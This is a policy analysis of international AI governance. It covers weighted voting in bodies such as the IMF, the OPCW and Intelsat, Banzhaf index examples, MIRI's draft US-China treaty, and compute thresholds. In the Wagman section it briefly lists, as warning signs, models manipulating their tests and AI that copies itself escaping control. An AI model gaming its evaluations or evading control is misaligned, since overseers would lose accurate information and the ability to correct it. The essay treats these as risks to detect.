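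The IMO's original convention reserved at least eight places on the Maritime Safety Committee for "the largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 Liberia and Panama ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, but the Assembly elected neither, partly on the argument that foreigners owned most of the ships under their flags. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that registered tonnage was the correct measure and that the Assembly had not followed the convention. Reserving seats for the states with the most AI chips would invite a similar dispute over whether to count chips by location or by owner.

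The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 41 members, who serve for two years. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allots seats to each region and reserves some of them, "as a rule", for the states in that region with the most significant national chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Of which for states with large chemical industries |
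|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Rotating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 |

Industry seats make up 16 of the council's 41 seats. Each region has its own ranking, so an African state can hold an industry seat with a chemical industry far smaller than that of a European state without one. The rankings use published international data, which leaves less to the judgement of sitting members, though regional groups may also consider other factors. Applied to AI, the same method would give seats to the states that lead AI development on each continent, not only to the United States and China. But each industry seat has only one vote, and decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so no region has nearly enough industry seats to block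 a decision with those seats alone.

Councils can grow when the founding text makes it practical. The ICAO Council began with 21 members and reached 36 through four amendments between 1961 and 1990, according to the Austrian Federal Chancellery. ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to Article 50(a)* (2016) raised the number to 40 to give members better-balanced representation. ICAO reports that enough states have now ratified it for the Council to consider calling a special Assembly session to elect the four extra members. Ratification took about ten years, which is slow for AI but much faster than the IAEA's reform. One difference is that the ICAO protocol fixed the number of ratifications required at 128 from the start, so the requirement did not rise as new states joined.

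### Votes by contribution in the IMF

IMF members have votes roughly in proportion to what they pay in. Each gets the same small number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, or financial subscription. In March 2025 the United States had 831,394 votes, Japan 309,657 and China 306,281, according to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025). A decision needs 50%, 70% or 85% of the votes, depending on its importance.

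The United States holds about 16.5% of the votes at the IMF. That is far too few to pass a decision alone, but just over the 15% needed to block one that requires an 85% majority, which no other country can do alone. In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that shifted votes towards China and other emerging economies, but it took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. The American veto comes entirely from the country's vote share and the 85% threshold, whereas the UN Charter explicitly grants a veto to the five permanent members of the Security Council.

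An Executive Board of 25 directors, most of whom represent groups of countries, makes the day-to-day decisions. A director casts all of the group's votes together, so a small country can gain influence by joining a group whose votes often affect the outcome, or by leading it. Guatemala ranks 83rd by voting weight, yet Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues place it among the ten most powerful countries on the Executive Board.

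### Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AI

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Under its interim agreements of 1964, members' votes were proportional to their investment shares. The United States, represented by a company called Comsat, began with 61%, and the agreements guaranteed that new members could not push that share below 50.6%. On important questions, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points, so at the start a decision took 73.5%. Comsat therefore needed the support of at least two other members, since the next-largest, Britain, had only about 8.4%.

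Intelsat's permanent agreements, which entered into force in 1973, tied each member's investment share to its use of the system and capped any one member at 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s without members having to renegotiate the formula.

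Researchers have studied this history to learn how several countries could jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, fit badly because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, while those projects had military or scientific ones. They call Intelsat "proof of concept" that countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together.

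In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill proposes a project founded by a small group of democracies. Votes would be allocated by equity, and the United States would hold 52%. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control over its chips and models among themselves. MacAskill says he is not confident in all the details, but he thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

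Intelsat supports the claim that a dominant country will sometimes accept less than full control, and later a smaller share. It supports the rest of the proposal less well. The United States had a near-monopoly on launching communications satellites in 1964, so its partners had no quick alternative, while China can already train frontier models. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger to anyone, but a rival AGI project outside the safety rules would defeat much of the proposal's purpose. The formula that diluted the American vote might not work for AI, because use of satellites spread around the world, whereas the largest American companies' share of AI computing power has been rising.

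With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide alone any question that requires only a simple majority.

### Measuring how often a vote matters

A voting power index measures that gap between a share of the votes and actual influence. The best-known index is named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer whose 1965 article *Weighted voting doesn't work* criticized the county board of Nassau County, New York, among others. The board's six votes had weights of 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, and a measure needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest votes were enough, and no measure could pass without two of them. The member with 21 votes therefore could never change the outcome and had no more influence than those with 2.

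The Banzhaf index is calculated from every coalition of members that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to one of these coalitions if the coalition would lose without it. Each member's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members, so the indices add up to 1.

Suppose an AI council gave the United States (U) 75 votes, China (C) 15, the European Union (E) 5 and all other states together (O) 5. These weights are illustrative but resemble an often-quoted split of the world's AI computing capacity. Four members can form fifteen coalitions, and the table lists those that would win under each of five possible voting rules.

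| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | Times critical (U, C, E, O) | Banzhaf index (U, C, E, O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | U, UC, UE, UO, UCE, UCO, UEO, UCEO | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 80 | UC, UE, UO, UCE, UCO, UEO, UCEO | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 90 | UC, UCE, UCO, UCEO | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 95 | UCE, UCO, UCEO | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 |
| 51, and at least three members | UCE, UCO, UEO, UCEO | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

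If a decision requires 51 votes, the United States can pass it alone and the other members have no power. At 80, it needs one partner, and any partner will do. China is critical only when it is the sole partner, because in a larger coalition another member's 5 votes would be enough. China's 15 votes therefore give it no more power than the EU has with 5. At 90, nothing passes without both frontier states, so the United States and China have equal power despite a fivefold difference in votes, and nobody else has any. At 95, the EU and the rest regain some power because the two frontier states need one of them.

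The weights are the same in every row. A delegation that fought for a larger share of the votes but ignored the quota (the number of votes needed to win) could gain nothing. The last row suggests a way to limit a dominant member without reducing its votes. In that row, the United States keeps its veto but has to persuade two other members, and China loses its veto. Real institutions use such double requirements. Amending the IMF's Articles of Agreement requires three-fifths of the members and 85% of the votes, and some decisions under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer require majorities among both developed and developing countries.

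Measurement errors can matter as much as the quota. Under Epoch AI's newer count, the United States would have 72 votes and China 10. If the EU still had 5 votes and everyone else together had 13, the United States and China would have 82 votes between them, too few to meet a quota of 90. The United States, the EU and the others would have exactly 90, enough to win without China. Revising an estimate by a few points would therefore end China's veto and lower its index from 0.5 to 0.125.

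The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, but the United States and the EU probably agree on AI more often than the United States and China do. The example also treats "all others" as one voter. If they were five states with one vote each, all five would have to agree before they could give the United States its 80th vote. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues warn that such indices miss informal influences such as a habit of consensus.

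The paper's own index counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. By that measure, the United States, Japan and China have equal power on the IMF's Executive Board, whether decisions need 50% or 85% of the vote. But at 85% only the United States can block a decision alone, so the index misses probably the most important fact about the vote. The paper's finding that higher quotas tend to equalise power also calls for caution. It is true when every member has to agree, but a quota just short of that can give one member a veto and leave the rest without one.

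### What happens when a vote fails

A voting rule also needs a default, meaning what happens if a proposal doesn't get enough votes. Under the 80-vote rule in the example, the United States can protect its own companies by voting no if the council needs 80 votes to stop a dangerous training run. If the council instead needs 80 votes to authorise a run, the United States can't go ahead without a partner. Its Banzhaf index is 0.7 in both cases, so the index doesn't reflect the effect of the default.

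Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection of another member, which is a short-notice search for evidence of a violation. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within twelve hours to stop it. That takes 31 of 41 votes, so a suspected state can't block an inspection with only a few allies, and eleven members can ensure it proceeds by not voting to stop it. There is little evidence that this works, because no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

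Under consensus rules, the default is usually the status quo, because a single refusal blocks any change. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, and *Governing dual-use technologies* reports accusations that Russia blocked updates to its control lists. When a technology changes every few months, keeping the old list is often a bad decision. The MIRI draft agreement proposes a council that would begin with only the United States and China. Even under majority voting, either could block a change, because a majority of two requires both members.

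The clear advantage of consensus is that a state is more likely to apply a rule it agreed to than one it voted against, which matters when that state controls most of the chips. A reasonable compromise might require consensus for the treaty's basic obligations and a lower voting threshold for technical updates, with the stricter rule applying until the council agrees to relax it.

### Who would sit on the board of the International AI Organization

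The International AI Organization (IAIO) that Trager and colleagues propose would have a board modelled partly on the IAEA's. States with the most advanced AI industries would have greater say in running it, and their representation would change as other states developed advanced capabilities. States without frontier developers would also have seats, as would technical experts and civil society groups. The proposal does not specify how many seats each group would get, who would rank the states, how many votes a decision would take, or whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. Trager and colleagues think the permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests in AI than in aviation or in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

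Trager and colleagues argue that giving powerful states extra influence can be worth some loss of equality, because those states may not join without it. The argument is sound for any state with a good alternative to joining.

The record of existing bodies only partly supports the argument. Russia has stayed in ICAO and the IMO without a council seat, so powerful states sometimes remain in organisations that give them no special place. But Russia had a strong reason to stay, because its ships and aircraft need access to other countries' ports and airspace. An AI developer with a large home market depends less on foreign permission, and the United States already rejects centralised control of AI. For the United States, a reserved seat seems more likely to be too small an inducement than an unnecessary one.

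The main objection to special seats is that they would entrench the states that are ahead today. India made this complaint in 1956, and Iran did so more recently, in a statement quoted by Mayhew, about the IAEA Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Assigning seats by capability partly answers the objection. China joined the IAEA Board this way, whereas the permanent seats on the Security Council belong to five named states however the world changes. But a board's own rules can affect capability. If the IAIO capped the computation anyone could use in training, it might reduce the danger but also freeze the ranking that decides who gets the seats.

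A further difficulty is that, with so few frontier states, equal votes would give them either very little protection from being outvoted or a veto each. The IAEA, with its ten most advanced members, does not have this problem. On a board of fifteen, for example, the United States and China might hold one seat each, other states eight, and experts and civil society five. If decisions required two-thirds, or ten votes, the other thirteen members could overrule both frontier states together. Neither would be likely to accept that. If the drafters therefore also required a majority of the frontier states, both would have to agree, so each could block any decision.

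If more countries caught up and there were five frontier states, a majority would be three and no single state could block a decision. But the United States and China have a reason to keep the others out, since every new frontier seat would weaken their vetoes. Under the IAEA's procedure, the outgoing Board decides which states are most advanced, so the two states with the most to lose would help make that choice. The chemical-weapons rule is a better model. If the IAIO ranked states by published data, and its founding text fixed the measure and the date of each review, a third country could claim its seat without first persuading the two that already had one.

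## Joint control by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) builds its draft treaty around a veto for each frontier state, though such a veto looks like a defect on a large board. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt the training of more powerful AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. It would put the United States and China jointly in charge of the halt.

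### Two members with a veto each

Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, sets overall policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites and appoints a Director-General. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, check how developers use them and keep the technical definitions up to date. Only Council members fund the regular budget.

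Every proactive decision by the Council needs consensus, so either government can block it. Either can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can end it early. If recall also needs consensus, as the general rule implies, neither government can appoint or dismiss a Director-General alone. But a Director-General who wants a second term needs both governments' support, and so has a reason to avoid offending either. The draft has no provision for an interim Director-General if the two governments can't agree on a successor.

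Normally the Technical Body proposes technical changes and the Council can veto them. But if waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on computation used in training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose someone publishes a training method on 1 March that needs a tenth of the usual computation, and the Director-General cuts the limit tenfold the same day. If China approves the cut and the United States doesn't, the old limit returns on 31 March. It is unclear from the text whether a member could use its general veto to end the cut sooner. A real treaty would have to settle that, because a veto on the first day would make the emergency power useless.

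### American and Chinese approval for training in other countries

Article IV gives the two states direct power over developers everywhere in the coalition. It applies to training runs above a monitoring threshold, which sixteen high-end 2025 chips would reach in about a week. Before such a run starts, inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes.

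If a university in São Paulo wanted to train a Portuguese-language model of this size, Brazil would have to report the run to the Technical Body and submit all the training code and data. If the American inspectors then approved the run but the Chinese inspectors refused, it could not start. The draft does not limit the grounds for refusal. Brazil could dispute the refusal, but the dispute would go to a Council on which China has a veto.

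The same rule applies inside the two leading countries. Chinese inspectors could stop a run in California, and American inspectors could stop one in Hangzhou. Each government therefore has a reason to be fair, since the other could answer an arbitrary refusal with one of its own. Brazil could not retaliate this way because it has no power to refuse runs. The Technical Body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology, or presume approval for them, but either Council member could veto the exemption.

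### What the other parties may do

Other states that join can complain, advise and take part in some of the work, but they have no vote on the Council's decisions.

| Matter | What another party may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, budget and Director-General | Join a Council debate, with access to sensitive information, if invited | Vote |
| Amendments | Recommend them, and attend a review conference every three years | Block them |
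| Restricted research | Send a representative to the division that defines it | Override a Council member's veto |
| Training | Allow small runs without asking anyone | Allow a monitored run without American and Chinese approval |
| Suspected violations | Question another party, which has five days to explain, and request an inspection | Order an inspection or make the Council find a violation |
| Information | Gather its own intelligence | Demand the unfiltered access to the Technical Body's data that the United States and China get |
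| Enforcement | Take "protective actions" on credible evidence, with military force as a last resort | Use them to seize territory or change a government |
| Withdrawal | Leave with twelve months' notice | Keep its large chip clusters or advanced chip-making equipment |

The rule on amendments is the harshest of these. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees to it, so a state could be bound by terms it did not accept when it joined. If it then left, it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. An amendment to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that ratify it.

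### Why the drafters chose two

MIRI's drafters think no agreement can work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the rules to cover every country, and they expect the two powers together to attract nearly all the others. The inducements would include security and access to AI infrastructure, and states that still refused to join would face sanctions.

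They also want rules that can change quickly, which is easier if fewer governments have to agree. Suppose each Council member had an 80% chance of accepting a useful change, independently of the others. Two members would both accept it 64% of the time, all five members of a larger council 33% of the time, and all ten members of a still larger one 11%. Governments influence one another, so the real decline would probably be less steep, but a large council that decides by consensus would still be slow.

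The third reason is that the Council can grow. This partly conflicts with the second, because every new member would add a veto. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese, which seems more realistic than expecting it to grow. A middle power shouldn't join expecting a seat, since both existing members would have to agree to add it.

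### The objection to a duopoly

Under the draft, the United States and China would make rules for every country, including those that have never trained a frontier model but would bear part of the burden of the halt. The best reply to this objection is that most countries already have little say, as Washington's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models showed. The draft would at least bind the United States and China too, and they have the most frontier development to give up.

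That reply justifies giving the United States and China a veto, but not denying every other country a vote. Even on the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, so the five permanent members need the support of at least four elected members. On the MIRI Council, the United States and China could act without any other country's support. The drafters write that the Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no state has a veto on that board.

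Requiring most other parties, as well as both Council members, to support amendments could reduce the problem without removing either veto. Technical updates could keep the faster procedure. The treaty could also require inspectors to give written reasons for refusing a training run and allow appeals to experts from other countries. These additions might slow the process, but amendments to the basic terms should be rare, and delaying a training run matters little under a treaty meant to prevent most of them.

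### Deadlock

If the two members disagree, the existing restrictions stay in force. This is a fairly safe default for a treaty that limits training, because a government under pressure from its own companies can't relax the limits alone. The drafters consider this default a strength.

A fixed limit becomes looser as training gets more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate the drafters cite, then after two years of deadlock a developer could do within the limit what took nine times as much computation when the deadlock began. The draft's restrictions on research should slow these gains, but if they worked poorly, a state that wanted a looser limit could get one by refusing every update.

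Letting emergency restrictions stand until both members agreed to lift them would solve this problem, but an overcautious Director-General whom one government protected from recall could then shut down most of the other country's AI industry. Extending the thirty days to perhaps a year seems a better compromise. The two governments would have time to test whether the danger was real, and the Director-General still couldn't make permanent policy alone.

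### Protection from enforcement

Requiring consensus is most harmful when a Council member is the suspect. Under Article X, a challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States would have to approve an inspection of its own secret data centre. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, while parties outside the Council could not block either one.

The Security Council's record suggests that countries with a veto can act together against others but will block action against themselves. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. The MIRI draft includes an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come before protective actions. In a case against the United States or China, the accused country could use its veto there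 too.

The draft has partial answers. Monitoring at declared data centres is continuous and needs no vote for each visit. Each power runs its own verification, using satellites and intelligence services, and the Technical Body has to give both powers everything it learns. Whistleblowers can get asylum. A party with credible evidence can act without the Council's prior approval, starting with sanctions and escalating, in extreme cases, to sabotage or airstrikes.

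These measures would probably make large violations hard to hide. They do less to provide a credible response to violations, because military action against a nuclear-armed state could itself cause a catastrophe. They also lack a routine way for one member to investigate the other before either considers force.

Bilateral arms control offers a precedent. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) left verification to the two parties. INF allowed inspections at former missile production sites for thirteen years, including constant monitoring of vehicles at the gates. START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and its successor, New START, allowed each side up to eighteen a year. The inspected side could not refuse an inspection within these limits.

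The MIRI draft takes the two-party structure from these treaties but leaves out this right, which would be easy to restore. The draft already caps challenge inspections at twenty a year in any party's territory and lets the inspected party help choose the inspectors. Within that cap, each Council member could have the right to inspect the other without a vote. Some inspections would be attempts to find commercial secrets, but the same limits would restrain those too.

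Inspection rights don't determine what happens after a violation. The United States withdrew from INF in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build the same missiles. A two-party treaty is vulnerable both to cheating by one party and to competition from countries outside it. INF and START are also poor precedents for control over third countries, because they limited the two sides' own weapons and gave them no power to approve work in other countries' laboratories.

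### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman formerly chaired the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, where governments that distrust each other cooperate on standards against money laundering. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two states need to agree only on a few catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of AI that can copy itself, and on when to slow down or stop before reaching them. They would not need to agree on privacy, censorship or military use.

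Under this proposal, the two countries would choose early-warning indicators in advance. These could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or unusual increases in computing power. If the indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or stop. Wagman aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice, which would not require perfect verification.

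Simple arithmetic shows how demanding that aim is. Suppose cheating is worth G to a state if nobody notices. If others detect it, with probability p, the state loses that gain and suffers a penalty P. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pP on average, so complying is better when p is greater than G/(G + P). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, cheating and complying are equally good at a 20% chance of detection, and any higher chance deters cheating. If winning the AI race is worth 100 and the penalty is still 40, the chance has to exceed 71%. With no penalty, even near-certain detection doesn't deter cheating.

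A Council member that can veto any finding against itself faces no penalty from the Council, so the penalty has to come from the other state, most plausibly through sanctions or by resuming its own training. A government that fears superintelligence also has less to gain by cheating.

Wagman's indicators differ in how much they reduce the need for trust. Satellites and power records can reveal a large new data centre, but only the developer may know that its model has started to manipulate tests. Wagman suggests that independent evaluators inside companies could provide part of the technical infrastructure, but recognises that they don't solve the problem of trust between rival states. Someone also has to declare that an indicator has reached its limit, and if that requires both American and Chinese consent, either country could again veto it.

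An earlier essay, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), offers a possible answer. It proposes independent panels of public- and private-sector experts, with market access for those who comply and rising costs for those who don't. It calls an agreement between the United States and China "essential, but not sufficient" and looks to a broader coalition, such as the G20, to apply the pressure. This seems a better division of labour than the MIRI Council's, though the penalties would be weakest against the United States and China, which have the largest markets.

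### What the two governments have agreed

So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents. Their teams held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

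Trump and Xi Jinping then held a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September. They established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and promises another exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and says the exchange will take place in November.

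InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

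A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. But Washington couldn't use the channel until the company had reported the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that both governments would need domestic systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side.

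Chinese officials seem to have wanted more detailed rules. A commentary republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people involved in the Chinese negotiations, listed three subjects for the November talks: a shared grading of AI risks, a larger role for other countries, and rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and consequences for failing to report. The shared grading would come closest to a safety standard, because the two states would have to decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.

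The next session was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It remains unconfirmed whether the teams met that day or what, if anything, they agreed.

The clearest result in November came from a separate meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military action autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a 2024 understanding about AI and nuclear weapons, but it covers how armed forces use AI, not how developers test or release it. In the same week, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

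MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels. Later steps include regular disclosures about powerful AI systems and advance notice of major training runs. Binding limits come after those. The United States and China have started on the easiest parts. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

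Experts disagree about when the dialogue should take up rules for developers. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the two sides to talk next about what a developer must do before releasing a system. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone restrictions on releases until gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. Exchanging test methods could serve both aims. If American and Chinese evaluators each ran the same biological-weapons test on their own country's models and compared the results, they could learn whether a common requirement was practical before either government had to accept one.

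## Obligations that differ between states and between developers

Even if American and Chinese evaluators agreed on a common biological-weapons test, their governments would still have to decide which developers must run it and whether every country has the same duties. Most proposals use tiered obligations, meaning duties that differ between classes of models, developers or states. Models and developers are usually classed by the computation used in training, so that the duties for frontier models do not apply to a university's small model. States can be classed as they are in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids every other party to have the weapons. A regime can also treat members and non-members differently, for example by letting only members buy advanced chips.

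Actual proposals distinguish both between states and between developers, and whoever sets those distinctions decides whom the standard binds. Under the MIRI draft, a developer's duties depend on the size of its training run, but it can have a large chip cluster only if its country has joined the agreement.

### Compute thresholds and who may change them

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its monitoring threshold at 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up a training run, and bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It separately limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. The ban would begin far below the current frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have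 probably passed 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026). The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The compute thresholds in other proposed treaties differ by up to four orders of magnitude. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10²¹ FLOP, in a treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP.

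| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | International regulation | The parties, meeting at least once a year |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | The Technical Body, unless the United States or China vetoes the change |
| MIRI draft, older models | 10²³ of further training | Ban | As above |
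| MIRI draft, new models | 10²⁴ | Ban | As above |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties on systemic risk | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government | The Secretary of Commerce |

Of the international bodies, the European Commission has the most freedom to change the threshold. It can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit, have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Neither can amend the act, but Parliament can block it by a majority of all its members, and the Council can block it by a qualified majority. Under the MIRI draft, either of two governments can block a change alone.

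The Commission has nevertheless left a threshold from 2023 in place, and a quick procedure for changing it is of limited use if the Commission can't decide whether to raise or lower it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

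Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the few most advanced models has to rise as developers use more computation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the 10²⁶ threshold as one of this kind, which should go up so that it only ever covers a small group of frontier systems. If the aim is instead to catch every model with some dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as developers learn to reach that capability with less computation.

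Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computation behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to rise 125-fold over three years, to about 1.3 × 10²⁷, to keep pace with the frontier. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a threshold meant to track a particular danger would have to drop 27-fold over the same period, to about 3.7 × 10²³, which is more than 3,000 times lower. France and Germany's request therefore makes sense only if the threshold is meant to track the frontier. A higher threshold would also tend to release smaller European developers first and leave the duties with American ones.

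Someone also has to decide what counts towards the total. The EU adds up all of a model's training. The MIRI draft caps further training of an older model at 10²³ FLOP, but its definitions don't settle whether two successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would count as one. Inspectors would have to approve both runs, so they would probably decide case by case.

### What a fixed threshold misses

Suppose a model must be trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that the computation needed falls threefold a year. After four years, the same capability would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of the original amount, and a ban fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would not cover the training run. Two or three months later, the run would also fall below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, and the developer would not have to report it to anyone. Sixteen of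 Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would need two years for the original run and about nine days for its equivalent four years later.

Lowering the thresholds solves this problem but extends the rule to many more developers. To keep the same margin, the coalition would have to cut its monitoring threshold by the same proportion, to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 would pass in a day and a half. A rule that began with a few companies in two countries would then cover university departments nearly everywhere. It would also be harder to enforce because, according to the draft, data centres with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 are quite difficult to find.

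Cheaper chips add to the pressure. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that continued and efficiency also tripled each year, the cost of reaching a fixed capability would fall about 400-fold in four years, from $10 million to $25,000 for a training run.

The threefold rate is probably too slow. It comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses that estimate, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the lowest computation used to reach each level of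 capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Needed after two years, starting from 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until it drops below 10²² FLOP |
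|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of both recent intervals) | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold (older estimate, rounded) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²² | 2 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 years |
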